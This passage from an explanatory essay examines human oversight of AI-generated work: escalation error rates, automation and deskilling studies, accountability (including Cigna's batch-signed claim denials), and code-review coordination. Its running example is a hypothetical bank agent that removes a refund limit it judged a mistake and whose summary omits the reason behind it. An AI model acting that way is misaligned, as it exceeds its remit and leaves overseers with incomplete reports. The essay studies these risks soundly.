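The researchers in those sessions had also chosen the goal, so the models only had to work out which step would lead to it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would probably call most of that prediction. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric in another Anthropic project, which studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. Claude agents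 designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so someone still had to judge how much the high score mattered.

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It also suspects that AI may eventually acquire this "research taste", as it has acquired other abilities. That seems plausible given the past year's results, but people can have reasons to keep a task other than being better at it. A bank's owners may want to choose for themselves how much risk to take with their money, even if a model would choose more consistently.

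### Who decides which cases are hard?

If people keep the hard cases, someone or something has to pick them out. When there are too many cases for people to sort, AI chooses which ones to escalate. That choice is itself a review task, and people never see the errors that the AI fails to flag.

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 of the bank's code changes and gets 50 verdicts wrong. It is unsure about 100 verdicts, including 30 of the wrong ones, and passes those 100 to an engineer who catches half of the errors they contain. The engineer corrects 15 verdicts, and 35 stay wrong. In general:

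overall catch rate = share of errors escalated × catch rate among escalated cases

Here that is 60 percent × 50 percent, or 30 percent. Even an engineer who never missed anything would leave 20 wrong verdicts in place, and nothing in the queue would reveal them. Since 30 of the 100 escalated cases do contain errors, the engineer might reasonably conclude that the AI escalates cases when it should.

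The bank could make the AI escalate more, but frequent escalation causes errors too. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) discusses agents that score how well an action matches the user's intention and block it if the score falls below a cutoff. The cutoff has to be checked against outcomes, which are only a rough guide to what the user intended. A cutoff set only to prevent machine errors also "quietly manufactures human error", because constant prompts train people to approve without reading.

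The paper proposes tying the cutoff to how easily people can reverse an action. That is sensible, but someone has to identify the action correctly. Restoring the 90-day limit takes a minute, but recovering money from customers who received two refunds may take months. An agent that considered only the code would classify the change as easy to reverse.

Some systems also adjust their own criteria for requesting review. The blogger Changkun warns against letting an opaque system set those criteria, and argues that the adjustments should follow explicit rules before moving to rules the software learns.

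### Writing the judgment down

Perhaps people don't need to see many cases, because they could make a judgment once, write it as a rule and have software enforce it everywhere, as OpenAI's team did with its engineers' objections to coding patterns. After the double refunds, the bank could add an automated test that fails whenever new code would refund a dispute the card network has already repaid. The test would keep working however many changes followed, and engineers wouldn't have to remember that the network may already have repaid a dispute.

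However, the 90-day limit was already a rule of this kind. Someone had made a judgment about the card network, turned it into a number and left out the reason. Writing it down would have helped the agent but would not have kept the rule up to date.

Suppose the card network later decides to handle disputes only after 120 days. Customers who complain between day 90 and day 120 now get no help from the bank or the network. The bank's software keeps rejecting their complaints, as the rule requires. Nobody has changed its code, so there is no pull request to review and no case to escalate.

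An AI that read the network's announcements might detect the problem before any employee did, if someone had given it access and a reason to connect them with the refund code. People often notice such problems during routine work, for example when a third customer in a week makes the same odd complaint. If software handles that work, people have fewer chances to notice them.

### The ironies of automation

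The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators end up watching the system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at watching a system in which little happens, and their attention fades within about half an hour. Taking over from the system is hard because skills decline without practice and someone who hasn't been running the process knows less about its current state. Systems also tend to fail in unusual conditions, which demand more skill from the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

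The first operators of automated plants had learned by running the plant by hand, which could hide the problem. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. Software companies may be in a similar position. In most of the reviews that Chen and Stratton studied, the reviewer already knew the code, presumably often from having written some of it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show much more about how people apply the skills they already have than about whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale of current AI use. A company's reviews could therefore stay good for years while fewer of its junior staff learned to do them.

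### Evidence on skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

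The programmers with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 percent. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, which matters most for checking AI's code, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and probably learned something by fixing them without help.

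The results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
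| Asked for code and explanations, together or in turn | 5 | 24 minutes | 68% and 86% in two subgroups |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the lowest scores came from those who left the checking to AI.

The experiment measured how well people learned a new skill in about an hour, not whether they lost an old one. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation.

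Other studies also suggest that how people use AI matters. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles without help, then with optional AI assistance, then without help again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. One possible explanation is that the elite programmers used AI to supplement their practice, while others used it to replace practice. The data are observational, so they can't establish that AI caused the difference.

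The best-known evidence that experts lose existing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They counted only examinations done without AI.

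*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, because each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

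But nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the two periods, so a different mix of patients, the season or another change at the centres could explain part of the fall. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI. Finding growths on a screen is also quite different from working out why a bank limits refunds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other kinds of review.

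### A minimum level of understanding

Losing some skills may be harmless, since a reviewer who forgets a programming language's exact syntax can look it up. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore ask how much understanding people must keep for their oversight to be meaningful. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and define it separately for each field, role and way of using AI.

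A person above the threshold has three abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. The bank's engineer would need to be able to challenge the agent's claim that the limit was a mistake (verification), work out the chain of causes without an AI summary if refunds went wrong (reconstruction), and recognise when missing information made it unsafe to proceed (boundary awareness).

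This differs from automation bias because an engineer who distrusts every AI summary might still be unable to trace a fault. Lin and colleagues propose testing people without AI, for instance by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. They expect a software team below the threshold to hand the debugging back to AI after each failure.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight collapses suddenly, because AI that works well masks what people have forgotten until something unusual happens. Their position paper presents no new data, and the evidence on skill fits a gradual decline just as well. For example, the Polish doctors still found adenomas, but fewer than before.

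A single minimum may also be hard to define. As *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out, whether someone understands enough depends on who they are, what they need to understand and why. Lin and colleagues allow for this by setting a threshold for each role, but a large bank might then need dozens of thresholds.

A more serious objection is that better AI could make human understanding unnecessary. Lin and colleagues reply that fewer failures give people less practice, which leaves them less prepared for the rare failure that matters. This reply explains why understanding would decline, but not why people would still need it. If another AI could diagnose the rare failures more reliably than a well-trained engineer, the engineer's understanding would add little to safety, though it might still matter for other reasons.

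### Researchers who no longer read the code

Some people who build AI describe themselves in ways that sound close to the threshold. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI barely looks at raw code anymore, and he wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, roon, who said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

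OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that staff manage groups of agents instead, Hvylya reports. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These remarks come from only a few people, not a survey, and people who don't edit code may still read it. Someone can also understand a system without reading every line. Few people worry that programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces from their programs. But a compiler translates precise instructions according to fixed rules, while an agent that receives a customer's complaint has to decide what the instruction means. The bank's agent made its mistake at that step.

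Researchers who don't read the code could still understand it through tests, design documents and experimental results. If AI produces those too, they have no independent view of the code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop". It adds that people who use agents have to supervise them while pursuing their own goals, which is mentally demanding.

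Researchers working on scalable oversight have mostly prepared for AI whose work is too difficult for experts to follow. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI work could overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. The Anthropic employee's confusion would fit their account, since each piece of work might have been easy to understand on its own.

### What would show that the threshold exists

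Researchers could test the idea by measuring engineers' understanding of a system without AI, then planting faults in a copy of it and recording how many each engineer traces within an hour. These invented results show what they might find:

| Score on the unaided test | Faults traced if ability fades gradually | Faults traced if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
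| 40% | 40% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% |

A sharp drop at a similar score across several systems would support Lin and colleagues' claim of a threshold, but engineers with high scores may be better at tracing faults for other reasons. The researchers would therefore also need to train a random selection of the low scorers and see whether their results jumped once they passed the supposed threshold. Another group should work on the same faults with AI. If low scorers with AI did as well as high scorers, even on faults that had misled the AI reviewer, the threshold would matter much less for that job.

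Keeping the unaided group from using AI could be harder than it sounds. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the participants supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

The time limit could also create a sharp drop by itself. Suppose the bank sends out refunds every hour. An engineer who needs 50 minutes to find a fault can stop the next batch, but one who understands slightly less and needs 70 minutes can't. That would still be a real threshold for the bank, but the bank could move it by sending refunds once a day.

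## Who answers for a review that AI performed?

An engineer who can no longer trace a fault in the refund code may still be named on the approval that let it in. When the bank discovers the double refunds, someone will look up that name and call the engineer accountable, a word that can mean at least four things.

| Kind of accountability | What it means | The bank's engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Having to give reasons for the decision | Must tell a manager why they approved the change |
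| Liability | Facing penalties under a law, contract or professional rule | Could lose a bonus or the job |
| Blame | Other people hold the harm against them | Becomes the person who broke refunds |
| Repair | Being able to correct the harm and prevent a repeat | Can't recover the money or change what the agents put in their summaries |

A sign-off can establish the first three, because they require little more than a record connecting a person to a decision. The engineer will have to explain the approval even if they can only repeat the summary. But repair requires authority over other systems and other people's work, and clicking "approve" doesn't give anyone that authority. An audit partner is better placed because they can order more tests before signing if they doubt the evidence.

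### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems, along with the media coverage of them. Elish argued that people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. As EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. This can happen without a company intending it, simply because the operator is the easiest person to find.

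Amazon's March 2026 response to outages on its shopping site is a possible example. The Financial Times had linked some of the outages to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that AI had written none of the code involved and that only one incident involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and attributed it to "user error".

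The engineer could perhaps have checked the advice, and Amazon also faulted its own systems for letting the error spread too far. But calling it "user error" puts the blame on the last person involved rather than on whoever left the wiki out of date or let the tool rely on it. Amazon had used the same phrase about an earlier outage in its cloud business. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accuses the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to avoid admitting that an AI tool might have played a part. The public facts don't settle whether this critic is right about the company's motives.

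### The case for making someone liable

Shielding reviewers from all consequences is also a problem, because someone who faces consequences for a mistake has a reason to look for it and to complain about summaries that leave things out. If nobody faces consequences, everyone can assume that somebody else is checking.

How strong that reason is depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose one in 100 of the agents' changes is faulty, a careful look catches half of the faults, and each fault that gets through costs the engineer personally the equivalent of 20 hours' work. Looking carefully then saves the engineer, on average:

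0.01 × 0.5 × 20 hours = 6 minutes per change

A self-interested engineer would spend up to six minutes on each change. If the agents improve until one change in 1,000 is faulty, that limit falls to 36 seconds. The bank could restore the incentive by making the penalty ten times as harsh, but that would also give engineers more reason to reject sound changes, since nobody punishes them for doing so.

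The argument that liability leads people to demand better systems works best for people who can get them. An engineer who refuses to sign has little leverage if a colleague will sign instead. The bank chose the agents and can change the summaries, so it could do much more with the same incentive. But if it can pass the blame to the engineer, it has less reason to fix either. Holding only the engineer liable could therefore make the bank's reviewers more careful while making its system worse.

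### Accountability in the flight simulator

Psychologists have tested whether accountability makes people check automation more carefully. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how much people can miss when they rely on an automated aid. In a simulated flight task with 80 students, half had an aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

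The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. They could see gauges that contradicted the aid, and the researchers had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100, so an employer who looked only at the total would have judged it a success.

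In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So it seems to matter what an organisation holds people accountable for. Reviewers have a reason to check the evidence if they must justify wrong approvals, but a reason to hurry if they must justify a long queue.

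The results were less encouraging for professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights, and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. When they reanalysed the data, pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors. That comparison can't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, an earlier paper by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also drew attention to people who perceived themselves as accountable.

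Perhaps the pilots already took their work so seriously that an experimenter's demand added nothing. If so, a bank can't expect much from reminding experienced engineers that their names are on the approvals. The bank might even weaken their sense of responsibility if it gives them no real choice, as happened to the people who oversaw a drone in *Don't blame me*.

There is little research on accountability between people and automation, as Wilkins notes in a thesis at Arizona State University. Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can raise performance. But the experiments mostly concern the first kind of accountability, having to justify oneself, and don't show what the threat of a lawsuit would do. The results of the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered suggest that money may not help much.

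A more basic limit is that accountability cannot supply information the reviewer was never shown. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and needed only to look. At the bank, the summary left out the card network, and making the engineer accountable would not have added it, although it might have led the engineer to ask someone.

### Cigna's doctors

One of the best-documented cases of signing without reading comes from health insurance. In late 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter.

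In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna produced such letters. Its system, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), worked roughly like this:

1. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments with the conditions for which it would pay for each.
2. Software compared each claim with the list and picked out those that didn't match.
3. A medical director signed the resulting denials in batches.
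4. The patient received a letter and could appeal.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

The system made financial sense because reviewing and denying a claim the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for inexpensive tests had been cheaper than denying them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled, which made them answerable for speed. ProPublica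 describes no similar score for accuracy.

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The signature on the first denial identified a doctor he could complain about, but the correction came from someone outside the company.

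Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing giving both sides' positions, Cigna also disputed the 1.2-second figure and said the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

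Cigna's system was much simpler than a modern language model. Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the report, and matching codes against a list takes no machine learning. Many of the denials may also have been correct under Cigna's policies. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team that built the system, told the reporters that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. With so few appeals expected, reversals alone could not have shown how many denials were wrong.

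According to HealthLeaders, the report prompted a committee of the US House of Representatives to investigate. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, so the company faces the liability for denials that its doctors signed. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to issue the denials.

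In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", holding that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plan. The court treated the doctor's decision as more than the formal act of signing, which is close to the distinction between a review and a rubber stamp.

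The ruling was preliminary, though, so the court had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment, and it found that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx. The other three patients could proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to them as the plan's administrator. Two of them could also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. That claim rests on a state requirement that a licensed doctor make such decisions.

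No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials ProPublica counted. A company that weighed the savings in 2022 against the legal risk would have had to discount the risk heavily for the delay.

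### Who signs for AI-written code

Software projects have begun to write down who is responsible when AI does the work. Every contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, needs a "Signed-off-by" line, with which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who adds it must also review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

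For bug fixes, the rule adds that the assistant "must never send anything itself". It prepares the fix and leaves it for a person to review. This gives the person who signs some control, since other developers see nothing until that person acts. But an AI can still do everything up to that point, and nobody can tell from the line whether the signer read the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for the policy, promised to document it but did not commit to enforcing it.

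An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation also asked contributors to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line, but the current version does not. Dropping this request fits the view that the signer is equally responsible whatever tools they used. It also makes it harder to study whether AI-assisted contributions cause more problems than others.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, in which only 118 had a policy on AI. Of those, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required disclosure.

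The paper's own contribution is a 2026 survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries with experience of code review. They did not reject AI-written changes on principle, but their willingness to review one depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with a rationale that fitted the project, and had gone through more than the automatic tests. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and an identifiable owner after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer must supply the explanation and testing that the contributor skipped, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt".

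Reviewers want a change to have an owner after the merge so that someone will repair it if needed. A contributor who has an agent write a change and then disappears leaves the project with code that nobody there wrote or chose. These answers are about what people say they would do, and a reviewer with a long queue might be less particular. But they suggest that reviewers care less about who wrote the code than about whether someone will fix it when it breaks.

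The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). This rule would have put the responsibility on more experienced staff, but Amazon denies having introduced it. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for a staff meeting about outages, and the later one no longer named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor (Fortune, 2026). Amazon may have removed the phrase to correct an error or to avoid embarrassment, and the removal does not show that the rule took effect.

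Such a rule could help, because a senior engineer is more likely to know about something like the card network and have the standing to stop a release. It might not have prevented the one incident Amazon connected with AI, in which the engineer followed bad advice but the AI wrote no code. It would also give more changes to sign to senior engineers, who probably had little time to spare already.

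### How many approvals can one person answer for?

The limit depends on whether answering for an approval includes repairing the damage. Suppose an engineer has four hours a day for reviews. If t is the time they spend on each change, p the share of approved changes that later turn out to be faulty, and r the time it takes to repair one, then:

approvals per day = 240 minutes ÷ (t + p × r)

The developers Heander and colleagues watched took an average of 19 minutes per review. The other numbers here are invented, including the two hours for each repair. For simplicity, the engineer approves everything they review, after the author has fixed any problems the engineer found.

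| How the engineer reviews | Time per change | Faulty after approval | Approvals a day if others do the repairs | Approvals a day if the engineer does them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 19 minutes | 5% | 13 | 10 |
| Reads half as long | 9.5 minutes | 10% | 25 | 11 |
| Clicks after ten seconds | 10 seconds | 15% | 1,440 | 13 |

An engineer who never has to repair anything can approve over 100 times as many changes by not reading them. If the same engineer has to fix the faults that get through, skipping the reading gains only about three extra approvals a day. Having to do the repairs removes most of the temptation to rubber-stamp, without anyone having to catch the engineer doing it. This works only if someone notices the faults and traces them back to the approval.

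Stripe's agents produce over 1,300 changes a week, or about 260 per working day. An engineer who spends four hours a day on careful review can cover ten changes, so reviewing all of them would take 26 engineers. The real number could be much lower if most of the changes are small.

One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. At the average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the denials took about an hour a day. Giving each claim the four minutes that Los Angeles court attorneys have for a debt case would have taken more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

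Even the appeals would have been too much for one person. If 5 percent of those patients appealed, as Cigna expected, and each appeal took ten minutes, the appeals from two months of denials would have taken the doctor about 1,000 hours, roughly three times the working hours in that period.

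## What happens to coordination when AI reviews?

An engineer who reviews colleagues' changes learns what they are working on, and they learn what the engineer expects of them. Reviews also keep standards consistent across a team and give people a place to settle disagreements. A review can do all of this without catching any faults, so a team could become less coordinated when AI takes over reviewing, even if the AI catches more faults.

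### What developers expect and what they get

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared why people at Microsoft reviewed code with what their reviews contained. They watched 17 people at work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Of the programmers, 44 percent gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, but only 14 percent of the review comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small slips in logic. Another 29 percent suggested improvements such as more readable code. The next largest group was questions and answers about what a change was for.

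Finding defects still matters despite the gap, since one comment that prevents an outage can be worth a hundred about variable names. Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap mainly to a lack of understanding. Finding a defect in a change requires understanding it more deeply than tidying it does, and the people they interviewed struggled most to work out why someone had made the change.

All but one interviewee mentioned learning as a reason for review, yet only 12 comments explicitly pointed the code's author to something to learn from. Comments are a poor measure of learning, though, because people also learn by reading. One developer added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would hear about a change before it went into the codebase.

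Google's rules require three approvals for a code change, each with a different purpose. Another engineer confirms that the change is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the code agrees that it belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language confirms that it follows common practice. One person often gives all three. AI could probably take over the language check with little harm to coordination, but the owner's approval brings the change to the person most likely to know about something like the card network.

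Information can spread widely and quickly through code review, according to simulations in *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (Dorner and Mendez, 2025) based on six real review systems, including those of Microsoft, Spotify and Android. In a similar earlier study, *The upper bound of information diffusion in code review* (2023), information typically took fewer than five steps and less than five days to get from one participant to another. Both studies assume the best case, in which information spreads whenever it can.

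Suppose news of the card network has to pass through four reviews to reach the bank's engineer, and AI takes over half of all reviews at random. The chance that people still do all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 percent. In a real company, news can travel between two people by many routes, so much less of it would be lost than this suggests. The company could also have software message the right person directly, if the software could identify them.

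### What AI reviewers leave out

AI reviewers rarely ask why a change was made. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the opening comments of 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. More than 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31 percent of their opening comments were attempts to understand the code, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?"

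Between 85 and 87 percent of the conversations AI started ended after its first comment, compared with about half of those between people. A single clear comment can be efficient, but without a reply, people miss what they could have learned from one.

People also ask fewer questions when an agent wrote the code. Only 17 percent of their opening comments on such code sought understanding, and they more often made a suggestion without asking anything or naming a weakness. They may see little point in asking an agent for its reasons, or in teaching it. They still pass on some knowledge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research in which most human interventions on agents' changes were guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions and context. These explanations help with the current change, but the next agent, unlike a colleague, will need them repeated unless someone saves them.

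Developers don't expect review to go away. In the survey by Dorner and colleagues, 47 percent expected to spend more time on it in five years and 23 percent expected to spend less. The researchers worry that people will nevertheless understand less of their code. They think a reviewer should ask, "Could I maintain this if its author left?" An AI reviewer might accept code that only another AI could maintain. These concerns are the researchers' interpretation, not survey results.

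Agarwal and colleagues developed a fuller account from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. In their theory, automated review weakens knowledge sharing because people read less closely and the conversations in which senior engineers teach junior ones disappear. Engineering teams then build up "comprehension debt", code they have to maintain but don't understand, which makes their later reviews worse. Even attentive reviewers can build up this debt if they look only at a change's purpose and overall design. These are hypotheses, and the people who write such posts include many early adopters and vendors.

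Even before AI, review was often a poor way to share knowledge. In his newsletter post *Party of One for Code Review!*, which an AI review company sponsored, the programmer Kent Beck recalls changes that waited for days and admits he rubber-stamped some. He now works alone with AI and uses an AI reviewer to check that the code does what he intended and stays manageable, but he still misses having another person push back.

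### Is a job more than its tasks?

In *The task is not the job*, an essay in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano argues that forecasts of job losses go wrong by treating a job as a list of tasks, when firms actually buy bundles of tasks. AI takes over a task that is easy to separate from the rest (a weak bundle), but where separation is hard (a strong bundle), AI helps with the task and the person keeps the job. Travel agents lost bookings to websites because booking was easy to separate, and the agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips.

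*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this as a job with two tasks, in which AI either assists with one task or does it alone. Garicano's essay names three things that strengthen a bundle, and each applies to reviewers.

Unpredictable demand makes it hard to decide in advance who should do what. A moderator who opens an appeal doesn't know whether it will take ten seconds or require a careful reading of the user's history. If AI handles the easy parts and keeps handing over the difficult ones, the handovers themselves take time.

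Doing some tasks can also make a person better at others. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. An auditor who has read a client's contracts is also better prepared to question the client's estimates. A firm may still separate such tasks, because the time it saves is easier to see than the understanding its staff lose.

The measurement problem arises when several contributors produce something together and nobody can tell who contributed what. If AI drafts a review, an engineer edits it and a fault gets through, Garicano expects clients and regulators to want a person to hold responsible. This seems the weakest of the three for software, where logs can record who wrote each line and comment. The bank's logs would show that the summary left out the card network, but not whether the engineer would have refused the change after reading a better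 summary.

The tasks bundled into a reviewer's job could still be separated. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk, reports that Garicano sees unbundling as the real threat to workers, because only "shells" of jobs remain if coordination becomes easy enough. A reviewer whose only remaining task is to sign off on reviews has a job of this kind.

### Who decides when no rule applies?

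Garicano's other argument concerns residual decision rights, the authority to decide matters that no contract or rule covers. For example, a building contract may set a delivery date but not who waits when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so somebody has to decide.

Reviewers meet such conflicts too. Suppose the bank's support team wants to allow refunds after the 90-day limit because angry customers are leaving, while finance wants to keep the limit because late refunds are expensive. Reviewers can discover this disagreement by reading the code, but they can't settle it by applying a coding standard.

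Garicano gives three reasons why a person has to hold this authority for now. People share some information only with those they trust, since revealing it could weaken their bargaining position. The support team might tell a trusted manager that it could accept a 100-day limit, but wouldn't put that in a file the finance team can read. A human decision-maker can also lose their job or reputation over the result. And people more readily accept decisions they dislike if they consider the process fair.

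*Code review*, from the programming language project Carbon, advises an author and reviewer who can't agree to bring in someone else, typically at least an owner of the code and perhaps a project lead, or to put the question to a wider group. AI could summarise both positions and suggest a compromise, but the lead's decision settles the matter because the contributors recognise the lead's role.

Garicano concedes that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but points out that the courts, registries and licences that support human authority took centuries to build. These institutions matter most when a decision binds outsiders. Inside a company, a manager could announce that an AI will settle disputes over less than $100, and employees would accept its decisions because the manager backed them.

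### Moving the team's knowledge into files

The OpenAI team whose agents wrote an entire product has moved much of its coordination into the repository. Lopopolo reports that the team first tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to check. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs agents to more detailed documents, including design decisions, plans with progress logs, and quality grades for each part of the product.

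Software maintains much of this. Automated checks confirm that the documents link to each other and are up to date, while an agent looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. Other checks stop one part of the code from depending on another that it shouldn't use. Their error messages include repair instructions, so an agent sees the rule as soon as it breaks it. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that people must enforce common standards in every review.

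Knowledge in a repository can still fail to reach the people who need it. Google observes that engineers may not read every email but tend to respond to every review request. The bank's engineer might never have opened a document explaining the card network.

OpenAI's team was also small enough to settle disagreements by talking. Lopopolo's account doesn't show what happens when departments with different goals share a repository.

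### When nobody in an AI team takes charge

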